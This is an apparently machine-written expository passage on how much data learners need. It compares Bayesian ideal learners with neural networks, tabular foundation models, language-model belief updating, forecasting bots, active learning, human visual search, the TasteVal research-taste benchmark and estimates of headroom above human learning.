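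Training penalises the network for the square of its error. Among the millions of problems, many have five points that look almost the same but come from lines with different slopes. The network cannot tell these problems apart, so it has to give them all nearly the same answer. The answer with the lowest average squared error is the average of their true values. This is also the Bayesian prediction if the prior is the distribution of slopes in training, so nobody has to program Bayes' theorem into the network. The same argument applies to a language model, whose loss is lowest on average when it gives each possible next token its Bayesian probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, because the network does the heavy computation once, during training, and can then answer new problems quickly.

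Suppose the five points are at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the values of y are 4, −1, 8, 2 and 9. The usual way to fit a line is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. For a line through the origin, it gives

w(least squares) = Σxy / Σx² = 79/55 = 1.44

The Bayesian answer also uses the standard deviations of the noise, σ = 5, and of the slopes, τ = 1:

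w(Bayes) = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²/τ²) = 79/(55 + 25) = 0.99

Statisticians call this second formula ridge regression. It pulls the estimate towards zero because steep slopes are rare and the points are noisy.

| Method | Slope | Prediction at x = 6 | Average squared error in the slope, over many such problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.44 | 8.6 | 0.45 |
| Bayes' theorem | 0.99 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
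| Perfectly trained network | 0.99 | 5.9 | 0.31 |

Least squares would need about seven points to do as well as the Bayesian method with five. The prior is worth about two extra points however many points there are, so it helps a lot with five points and hardly at all with 500. The prior can also make the estimate worse. If the true slope were 5, far steeper than almost any line in training, the Bayesian estimate would average only 3.4, and its squared error would be about six times that of least squares. A network trained on these problems would probably make the same mistake.

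### Experiments with invented functions

In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on random linear functions of 20 variables. Given examples of a new function, it predicted further values about as accurately as least squares. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proved that a transformer of modest size can carry out least squares and ridge regression on the examples in its input.

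These networks might only have recognised functions they had seen in training. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this by varying the number of functions in training. With few functions, the network behaved like a Bayesian learner that considers only those functions, so it failed on new ones. Above a certain number, its predictions matched ridge regression, which is the Bayesian answer when any linear function is possible. This was not the best answer for its training data, which still contained a limited number of functions, but it allowed the network to learn functions it had not been trained on.

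*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) made the task harder by mixing two families of functions, one linear and one curved. An ideal learner has to infer both the family and the function from the examples, and the researchers could calculate its predictions exactly. After 200,000 training steps, the gap between the transformer's predictions and the ideal ones was below 0.01 on 1,000 test inputs.

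A transformer can also learn to indicate how uncertain its estimates are. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce the full range of plausible parameter values for several common statistical models. On real datasets, they did about as well as standard methods, which need a new calculation for each dataset.

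### Predictions from small tables

The most useful application so far is to tables, such as a spreadsheet with one row per patient and a column that records who recovered. Each row is one sample. For about 20 years, the best programs for filling in missing values in such a column built many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network, which means a network trained on invented datasets that together represent a prior. A computer generated about 100 million tables, each by drawing a random diagram of causes and effects, sending random numbers through it, and recording some of the results as columns. It also added the flaws of real data, such as missing values and irrelevant columns. The network learned to predict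 hidden entries in these tables. Given a real table, it reads all the rows at once and makes predictions without further training.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. On tasks that involved choosing a category, TabPFN averaged 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the best tree-based method with default settings. Four hours of tuning raised CatBoost to only 0.822. TabPFN's lead was smaller on tasks that involved predicting a number, where it averaged 0.923 to CatBoost's 0.872. CatBoost still won on some individual datasets.

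These scores do not show how much less data TabPFN needs than other methods. Balderton, an investor in the company behind TabPFN, says in its announcement *Prior Labs raises €9m* that the program needs half as much data as the next best model to reach the same accuracy. If so, existing methods used at least twice as much data as necessary on small tables, and a better prior was enough to halve the amount.

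Later versions handle much larger tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that a version for up to 50,000 rows matched a combination of many models that took four hours to tune. By September 2026, the limit was a million rows. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its strongest variant beat the best conventional method in 96% of comparisons on TabArena, a standard collection of 51 datasets, but beat Google's TabFM, its closest rival of the same kind, in only 57%. By November, two newer models, LimiX-2-1016 and Kumo-Tabular, were at the top of the TabArena ranking for predicting categories, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

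We cannot calculate how well an ideal learner would do on real tables, but we can compare a model with the best known method for each dataset. In *TabFM* (2026), choosing that method in hindsight would reduce TabFM's error on classification tasks by about 6%. The remaining room for improvement is at least this large, because a method nobody has invented yet could do better.

The advantage shrinks or disappears where we would expect a prior to matter less or be wrong. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that carefully tuned conventional networks still do better on very large tables. They also did better when the test rows came from a later period or from a new group, such as a hospital absent from the training rows, but this lead disappeared on tables with up to 100,000 rows.

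Medical data show a similar pattern. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the previous version, TabPFN-3, scored slightly higher than a tree-based program on a diabetes dataset (0.842 versus 0.828), though the difference is within the margin of error. On records from two large hospital databases, it scored clearly lower (0.792 versus 0.819 and 0.759 versus 0.792). *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* also found that tabular foundation models had no advantage over older methods.

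### Language models and biased coins

A language model's prior comes from its training text, and nobody can write it down. We can still test how the model updates its predictions on tasks where we know the ideal answer.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted the experiments with bags of poker chips. They showed language models 100 flips of a coin, one at a time, and read off the probability of heads that each model gave for the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the ideal answer is

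P(heads) = (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next flip after 75 heads in 100 flips is 76/102, or about 75%. In a study of seven open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, much as people's do in experiments with poker chips. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but their estimates were often too close to 0% or 100%.

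Some of this overshooting may come from the wording of the question. The models had to predict the next flip, and the best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A model that gave its best guess would look overconfident even if it had estimated the coin's bias perfectly. The smaller models also gave noticeably different answers when all the flips were in one message, although the evidence was the same.

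Other studies disagree about whether language models update too little or too much. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model it tested updated too little, but that larger models were more consistent with Bayes' theorem. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models updated roughly as they should and that most errors came from poor priors, such as expecting heads too often before seeing any flips. With enough flips, the effect of the prior faded. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models came fairly close to Bayesian updating in simulated court cases, but that telling them to follow Bayes' theorem did not remove the remaining errors.

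These mixed results are not surprising, because training on text pushes a model towards the Bayesian prediction for text, and people rarely write down 100 flips of a biased coin. When someone does, it is often in a story or a textbook, where the next flip may depend on what the author wants to show. A model could therefore predict such text correctly and still be wrong about a real coin.

### The same evidence for people and models

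Few experiments give people and language models the same evidence and compare both with an ideal learner. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes the best one. A player has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. Three show red half the time, and one shows red 90% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is the one that favors red.

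Each red makes a button 1.8 times as likely to be the right one, relative to the others (0.9/0.5), and each green makes it one-fifth as likely (0.1/0.5). If a player presses one button five times and sees four reds and a green, its weight becomes 1.8⁴ × 0.2, or 2.1. The three untouched buttons each have a weight of 1, so the pressed button has a 2.1/5.1, or 41%, chance of being the right one.

Forty-six people played 100 games each and were right about 61% of the time, while a perfect player would be right 67.8%. Guiomar and colleagues divided this gap into two parts by calculating how often each player would have been right had they drawn the best conclusion from the colours they saw. People lost 5.8 percentage points by drawing the wrong conclusion and only 1.5 by pressing uninformative buttons. Language models that reasoned at length before answering lost an average of 2.9 points through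 wrong conclusions, half as many as people, but lost more than people through their choice of buttons.

Without the extra reasoning, the models lost 10.9 more points by drawing wrong conclusions, and most of them gained little from longer games. In one game, the open model gpt-oss-20b concluded early that the button was C and kept that answer when later evidence pointed to A. With more reasoning, it switched to A. Extended reasoning apparently lets a model keep a running count, which is hard to do in a single step. A model that can run code should handle even very long sequences easily, because it can calculate the Bayesian answer directly.

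*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested whether people and models update consistently with their own stated beliefs. Both came close to the Bayesian answer, but the models made the task trivial. GPT-4o almost always rated the evidence as impossible under one of the two hypotheses, which left only the other one possible.

Learning a language is a richer test. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 Pro had learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book, a word list and example sentences. Its translations were about as good as those of a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that such models learn mostly from the book's example sentences and gain little from its explanations of grammar, which might help a person more. More recent models also match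 people on many ARC-AGI puzzles. But models start these tests with far more knowledge of other languages and puzzles than people have, so equal performance does not imply that they infer equally well.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tests the same ability on practical questions, such as what petrol will cost next month or whether a company will go public by a certain date. Nobody knows the answers in advance, so a model cannot have memorised them.

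The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between professional forecasters and bots, which are programs that search for news and ask language models for a probability. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals and of the ten best bots, then scores each question as

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

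The bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they improved to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could be about six points better. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Both teams can read the same public news. If they had exactly the same information, any difference in accuracy would come from how well they used it. On that assumption, the tie means that the bots, which used to use the evidence much less well than some of the best human forecasters, now use it about equally well.

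However, the two teams do not have the same information. A language model has read about thousands of past elections and product launches, and can go through far more articles than a person can. Suppose the professionals find evidence worth 1 bit on some question and use 80% of it, while the bots find evidence worth 1.6 bits and use only half. Both end up with 0.8 bits and tie, even though the professionals are much better at inference. The professionals also had some advantages. In the spring contest, they had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had an hour and a half.

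A second comparison points the same way but is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a system that can see the market price can do well by staying close to it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar objection and says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's client work, although the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

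AI forecasters also seem weaker on less familiar kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse when asked how one event would change the probability of another. They have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, but so have the best human forecasters. In summer 2026, both gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI has since solved one.

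Nobody can calculate the ideal forecast for a real event, so when two teams tie, we cannot tell whether both are close to the limit or both miss most of the evidence. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this problem with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can save a game, replay it many times from the same point and count how often each outcome occurs. They would then know the true probabilities and could measure how far human and machine forecasts are from them.

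## Choosing which data to collect

Most of the learners compared so far learned from whatever data they received. A learner that can choose its observations may need far fewer, because it can skip those whose results it could already predict.

### Finding a threshold

Suppose a new alloy melts at some unknown temperature between 0°C and 1,000°C. Each test counts as one sample and shows only whether a piece melts at the temperature tested. The best plan is to start in the middle, at 500°C. If the piece melts, the next test should be at 250°C, and if it doesn't, at 750°C. Each test halves the range, so ten tests narrow it to 1,000/2¹⁰, or just under 1°C.

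Suppose someone picks the temperatures at random instead. The melting point must lie between the nearest test below it and the nearest test above it. After n tests, each of these is on average about 1,000/n degrees from the melting point, so it takes about 1,000 tests to bring them within 1°C. Reaching a precision of a thousandth of a degree takes 20 chosen tests or about a million random ones.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* describes the same saving for a learner that can only choose among existing examples. Such a learner could sort 1,000 unlabelled examples and find the threshold by paying an expert for about ten labels.

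### Expected information gain

A general rule for choosing an experiment is to pick the one with the highest expected information gain:

expected gain = uncertainty before the result − average uncertainty after it

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, measure uncertainty by entropy, which we can express in bits. If a result is free of error and has a probability p of being positive, the expected gain is

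−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

A test with two possible results gives an average of one bit of information if one result has a probability of 50%, but only 0.08 bits if it has a probability of 99%. Choosing each temperature to halve the remaining range gets a full bit from every test. Most tests at random temperatures soon gain nothing, because the result at those temperatures is already certain.

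When results contain errors, a good experiment has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who already knew the answer to the question being studied. This is because the expected information gain equals the current uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the answer. A coin toss is hard to predict, but it reveals nothing about the coin's alloy, because knowing the alloy would not make the toss easier to predict.

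After each result, the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and recalculates the gains. Rainforth and colleagues say this usually works better than fixing all the experiments in advance. Choosing every temperature for the alloy beforehand would take far more tests, with 999 evenly spaced ones needed to reach a precision of 1°C.

### When choosing helps less

Simple halving is unreliable when test results can be wrong. If one result in ten is wrong, the chance that ten results are all right is only 35%, and an error on the first test sends every later test to the wrong half of the range. *Human Active Learning*, by Castro, Kalish and colleagues, describes a remedy that Michael Horstein proposed in 1963. The learner keeps a probability for every possible melting point and always tests at the temperature with equal probability on either side. If the piece melts in the first test, at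 500°C, the lower half of the range gets 90% of the probability, so the next test is at 278°C instead of the 250°C that simple halving would use.

For a variant of this method, the average error after n tests, as a share of the range, is at most

2 × (1/2 + √(ε(1 − ε)))^(n/2)

where ε is the share of results that are wrong. With 10% wrong, about 68 tests are enough for a precision of 1 part in 1,000. With 40% wrong, the guarantee takes about 1,500. Random tests suffer from errors too, so the learner still gains by choosing. It gains less if the errors are concentrated near the threshold, because the most useful tests are then the least reliable.

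Choosing which data to collect helps least when the learner is searching for something rare. Suppose the alloy is magnetic only within a band one degree wide. Almost every test will be negative, so each gives only about 0.01 bits of information, and no plan is better than trying one temperature after another, which takes about 500 tests on average. Once a test has hit the band, the learner can find its edges quickly by repeatedly halving the interval that contains each one.

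Dasgupta proves that the same problem arises in two dimensions when a straight boundary cuts off only a small slice of the data. But having many dimensions is not necessarily a problem in itself. If the boundary is known to pass through the centre of evenly spread data, the number of random examples a learner needs grows in proportion to d/e, where d is the number of dimensions and e is the tolerated error rate. If the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, the number it needs grows no faster than d × log(d/e). With 100 dimensions and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 random examples or one to two thousand chosen ones.

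A wrong model can also mislead the learner, because the learner uses it to estimate how much each test will reveal. Someone sure that the alloy has a single melting point will run most tests close to that temperature, and may never find out that it also softens at a much lower one, which random tests would be more likely to reveal. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes one measure of how much information an experiment gains or loses relative to the true model, and another of how well the experiment would expose a faulty model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for experiments that remain informative in the worst case. Rainforth and colleagues say that rules of thumb may work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

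### How well people choose questions

Castro and colleagues gave 33 students a version of the threshold problem using computer-drawn "alien eggs" that ranged from spiky to smooth. Spiky eggs usually hatched snakes and smooth ones usually hatched birds, and the students had to find the shape at which this changed. Fourteen students chose which eggs to hatch, and 13 saw eggs chosen at random. Each student hatched 45 eggs in each of five sessions, in which 0% to 40% of the results were wrong.

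Students who chose their own eggs did clearly better than those given random eggs when few results were wrong. Their error shrank by a roughly constant percentage per egg, as theory predicts for a learner that chooses well. With random eggs, students learned more slowly than the fastest rate theory allows, and in two of the five sessions they showed no significant improvement.

But the students who chose did so far less well than possible. When every result was correct, each egg reduced their error by about 3%, while perfect halving would have reduced it by 50%. When 10% of results were wrong, they needed about 3 times as many eggs as Horstein's method guarantees for the same proportional improvement, and when 20% were wrong, about 1.8 times as many.

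The first comparison is unfair to the students because they could barely distinguish eggs less than 0.06 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Perfect halving reaches that limit after four eggs, so the other 41 could hardly have helped anyone with human eyesight. The hardest session is also a poor test. When 40% of results are wrong, 45 results carry at most 1.3 bits in total, so there was little to learn, and choosing gave no visible advantage.

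In a third group, six students saw eggs that an algorithm had chosen. They did better than the others in the noisier sessions, but mostly because they noticed that the algorithm's choices were getting closer to the answer and copied the latest one.

People also seem to test their own ideas too narrowly. Given a rule of the form "if p, then q", they often check cases of q to see whether p is true and ignore cases where q is false, though only the latter can disprove the rule. Castro and colleagues note that other researchers attribute this apparent error to a faulty analysis of the task, including Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who argue that people's choices make sense if the goal is to gain information.

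For example, suppose 10% of the guests at a wedding ate oysters and 20% of the guests fell ill. A doctor thinks it equally likely that the oysters made everyone who ate them ill or that they had nothing to do with it. The expected gain from questioning one guest is then:

| Guest | Question | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ate oysters | Did you fall ill? | 0.61 bits |
| Fell ill | Did you eat oysters? | 0.15 bits |
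| Stayed well | Did you eat oysters? | 0.05 bits |
| Did not eat oysters | Did you fall ill? | 0.01 bits |

A healthy guest who ate oysters would disprove the rule, but few healthy guests ate them. Asking an ill guest is therefore about three times as informative as asking a healthy one, so people's preference for cases of q is sensible. This defence depends on oysters and illness both being uncommon. It also doesn't fit the usual laboratory task, in which the rule covers only the four cards on the table, so turning over a q card cannot disprove it. People may be applying a habit there that is useful in other situations, as with their conservatism about poker chips.

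### Where people look

People also choose data whenever they move their eyes, because they see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze. Each sample is one fixation, a pause of about a quarter of a second between eye movements.

Najemnik and Geisler (2005), in *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, hid a small striped patch at one of 85 places in a noisy background. They had measured how well each viewer could see the patch at different distances from the centre of gaze, and gave their ideal searcher the same eyesight. After each fixation, the ideal searcher updates the probability that the patch is at each place. It then chooses the next fixation that would give it the best chance of locating the patch correctly.

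People needed almost as few fixations as the ideal searcher. They did far better than a simulated searcher that looked in random places, even one that never looked at the same place twice. The two main viewers were Najemnik and Geisler themselves, but a third, who did not know the purpose of the study, performed similarly.

A searcher that always looks at the most likely location of the target needs only 0.5 to 2 more fixations than the ideal searcher, so people could come close to the ideal with this simple rule, without working out the best place to look. Remembering earlier fixations in detail brings little benefit, which helps to explain how people search so well with a poor visual memory.

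Other experiments have used displays on which people's usual search habits work poorly. Nowakowska, Clarke and Hunt, in *Human visual search behaviour is far from ideal*, asked people to find a tilted line among many others. On one half of the screen, the other lines were so similar to each other that people could spot the target from the centre and didn't need to look there. Only one of 14 people almost always avoided that half. On average, people made about half their fixations on each side, and when there was no target, each unnecessary fixation added 0.36 seconds to the search. A perfect searcher could therefore have used about half as many fixations.

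In *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets* (Morvan and Maloney, 2012), the best strategy changed abruptly when three objects on the screen were far enough apart, but no observer changed strategy. People may also choose badly because they hurry. *Efficient saccade planning requires time* (2025) found that people took longer to start moving their eyes in conditions where a larger share of their eye movements were efficient.

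People therefore seem to rely on good general habits for choosing what to look at, rather than recalculating the best choice for each new task. A machine that did recalculate would gain little over people in an ordinary search but more in an unusual one.

### Machines that choose experiments

Calculating the expected information gain takes a lot of computation because the learner has to consider many possible results and work out what it would believe after each one. With the simplest method, making the estimate ten times as accurate takes about 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. Rainforth and colleagues say that the amount of computation was long the main obstacle to using the method, and that newer algorithms need much less. Choosing experiments well is thus another way to replace samples with computation.

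The method also needs a mathematical model of the experiment, which researchers on open-ended problems rarely have. They rely instead on judgement, often called research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results, on eight AI research tasks. The tasks included choosing training text for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

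The system under test proposes an experiment in words. A second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results without suggesting what to do next. The system under test then proposes another experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total, and a hidden test set determines the final score.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid each one to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours first. The experts directed the same coding agent with the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

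If the best expert takes 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, which corresponds to reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra had a multiplier of 1.6, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts.

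GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every three months (the interval is 1.7 to 5.0 months). The difference in final scores is smaller. Opus 5.5's final improvement over a weak starting solution was only 14% larger than the best expert's, and this measure has doubled every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Both trends can be real because learning curves flatten, so a slightly better researcher reaches the same score much sooner near the top of a curve.

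*TasteVal* counts an hour of computing on one chip as a sample. If we count experiments instead, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 per attempt and the best experts about 49. But experiments also vary in how much data they provide, since people usually changed one thing at a time, while Claude Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment.

The count also leaves out thinking, which was unlimited within the 120 hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though the difference could be due to chance. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so developers could afford much more thinking.

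None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component new to the research literature. The models and experts mostly combined or adjusted known methods, so the test shows which group does this more efficiently but gives little evidence about which would have more original ideas.

*TasteVal* also gives everyone the problem to solve. Choosing a worthwhile problem is harder to measure, because researchers disagree about what is worthwhile. In Anthropic's TASTE test, where the task is to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, human researchers agree with the reference answers only 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with research published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that research but fell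 far short on specific approaches. However, a proposal that nobody pursued could still be good.

The 2.3-fold advantage may not carry over to laboratory science, where feedback is slower and less reliable. *TasteVal*'s scores contain little noise and usually take less than ten minutes to calculate. Biologists also often have no exact score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop could be chance and the experts never attempted this harder version.

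A biologist may also wait weeks for a result that varies from one batch of cells to the next. The best experts in *TasteVal* first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This did little harm on tasks with reliable scores, but in a laboratory it could lead a model to spend months following up a result that was only noise.

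## Estimates of the total room above human learning

Each measurement of headroom applies to one kind of task, such as naming a shape in noise or working out which bag some poker chips came from. Forecasters would like a single figure for learning in general. The most detailed published attempt at one is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Davidson and Houlden put the limit of AI training 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above the human brain. They say the estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

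### An estimate measured in computation

Davidson and Houlden start with an AI system that can do all the research at an AI company. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴. As *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* explains, Ajeya Cotra reached the human figure by multiplying an estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁵ operations per second, by the roughly one billion seconds in 30 years.

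On these assumptions, the AI system's training is 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. Both figures are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden allow for a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. Adding the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of possible improvement beyond the brain gives a total of 6 to 16. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumed 10²⁹ operations for a then-hypothetical GPT-6 and estimated a total of 9 to 15.

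These are gaps in computation, which can differ greatly from gaps in data. Suppose a model with five trillion parameters trains on 50 trillion tokens, while a brain with 100 trillion synapses receives one sample per second for 30 years. The model gets 50,000 times as many samples, but it has a twentieth as many connections to update for each one, so it uses only about 2,500 times as much computation.

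For the room above the brain, Davidson and Houlden list seven possible improvements:

| Improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency | Would one learner need fewer samples? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller network on more data | 10 to 100,000 times | No, it would need more |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times | Yes, because of the material |
| Studying better material | 3 to 300 times | Yes, because of the material |
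| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Partly |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | Probably |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Yes |
| Better coordination between learners | 3 to 10 times | No, only a group would |

The low ends multiply to about 7,000, or about 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ends to about 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden set the upper limit at 10 orders by judgement, because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. They had originally miscalculated the high-end total as 12 orders. When a reader pointed out that it was 14, they corrected the total but left the limit at 10.

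A critic asked why a better learning algorithm should give a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a three-million-fold one. One of the estimate's two authors replied that they had asked people with relevant expertise to guess, and conceded that the basis for this figure was especially weak because it covered every improvement they hadn't thought of.

The reader who corrected the sum did not find 14 orders of magnitude so extreme, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. However, early transistors were much worse than anything evolution had produced, so they had more room to improve. The brain's energy efficiency is a closer comparison. The brain performs roughly 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, while Forethought estimates that physics would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ with ordinary computing. On these figures, evolution left a gap of almost 6 orders of magnitude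 in energy efficiency, though the gap in sample efficiency is not necessarily as large.

### Which improvements would save data

The largest item in the table is a saving in computation, not data. Davidson and Houlden call the brain "undertrained" because it has about 100,000 times as many synapses as it receives samples, whereas under the Chinchilla scaling law a network should receive about 20 samples per parameter. If the law applied to the brain, a smaller network could match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

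But with the 2022 constants, this network would have about 260 million parameters and need about eight billion samples instead of one billion, so all the savings would come from its smaller size. If a developer instead used as much computation as the brain does and aimed for the best possible performance, the network would need about 1.4 trillion samples, 1,400 times as many as a person gets.

The calculation also gives a reason to doubt that the law applies to brains. Language models with 260 million parameters and billions of tokens of training data already exist, and they are far less capable than people. A second of human experience may contain far more information than a token, but Davidson and Houlden say that the brain might follow a completely different law. An essay on the LessWrong forum offers a more natural explanation for the brain's size, which is that a lifetime limits how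 much data a person can receive, and a very large network learns well from limited data.

A learner needs fewer samples when its material is more relevant or better, even if the learner itself has not improved. Davidson and Houlden point out that even an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on relevant study, and that people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher. A person would also gain from a better textbook. The two improvements overlap, because leaving out irrelevant material is one way to improve a textbook.

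If copies of an AI system can exchange their internal states directly, a thousand copies can use what one has learned. This coordination reduces the data the group needs, but the copy that did the learning still needed just as many samples.

The other three items concern the learner itself. Some of the brain's physical constraints, such as the slow speed of nerve signals, make learning slower without increasing the data it requires. Others could mean that the brain needs more data. An image network can use the same weights everywhere in a picture, so it can detect a feature anywhere after learning it in one corner. The brain cannot share weights like this and may have to learn the feature more than once. Each synapse also adjusts based on what happens near it, while a computer can calculate how every parameter contributed to an error.

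The item on human variation assumes that combining the best mutations could raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. For the learning algorithm, Davidson and Houlden argue that evolution searches blindly and gets stuck with poor designs, such as a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started.

Multiplying only these three items gives a factor of 27 to 30,000. Including better and more relevant material raises it to between 240 and 90 million. Even the lower range may overstate the savings in data, because it measures savings in computation. If a developer splits those savings evenly, in orders of magnitude, between a smaller network and less data, the number of samples falls only by the square root of the total, a factor of 5 to 170.

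Davidson and Houlden's limit also concerns how much more capable a system could become with the same amount of training, whereas headroom is how much less data a learner could need to reach the same performance. Headroom is often much smaller. People in Lee and DiCarlo's experiment needed about four examples to tell two new objects apart with 75% accuracy. Every learner needs at least one example to find out which key goes with which object, so the headroom on this task cannot exceed about 4. But a person needs many millions of words to learn a language, so the headroom there could in principle be enormous.

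Past progress at a fixed level of ability has also been far smaller than these limits. According to Davidson and Houlden, Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, but found no examples of much larger gains over any period.

### What experiments have measured

Laboratory experiments give much smaller factors than Davidson and Houlden's upper estimates. *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics* reports that people reach an efficiency of up to about 50% in perceptual decisions, so the headroom there is a factor of 2 or more.

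People also lose some information because of where they choose to look. In *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*, participants uncovered small parts of a hidden pattern by looking at them, then decided what kind of pattern it was. Their choices of where to look were less efficient than an idealised algorithm's by a factor of 2.48. The algorithm also had less perceptual noise, no mistaken expectations and perfectly accurate eye movements, so poor planning accounts for only part of the difference.

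| Task | One sample | Headroom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two biased coins apart | A coin flip | 1 | Probability theory |
| Learning which feature of a face matters | A trial | About 1 | Peterson and colleagues |
| Perceptual decisions, at best | Part of a stimulus | About 2 | *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics* |
| Choosing where to look | A glimpse | About 2.5 | *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns* |
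| Becoming confident about a bag of chips | A chip | 2 to 5 | Edwards |
| Learning which direction of motion matters | A trial | More than 3 | Trenti and colleagues |
| Naming a solid object in noise | Part of an image | 13 to 37 | Tjan and colleagues |
| Identifying a four-letter word in noise | Part of an image or sound | About 100 | Dubois and colleagues |

The figure for motion is a minimum, because one trial helped the ideal learner more than three trials helped people. The figure for faces may be too low, because the viewers probably started badly.

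Some of this headroom exists only in the laboratory. Lu and Yuille (2005), in *Ideal Observers for Detecting Motion*, found that people were far worse at detecting motion than even a severely handicapped ideal observer. They suggest that people use general-purpose models of motion. An ideal observer tuned to the statistics of one laboratory display would lose its advantage where objects move in many other ways.

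### Why the factors cannot simply be multiplied

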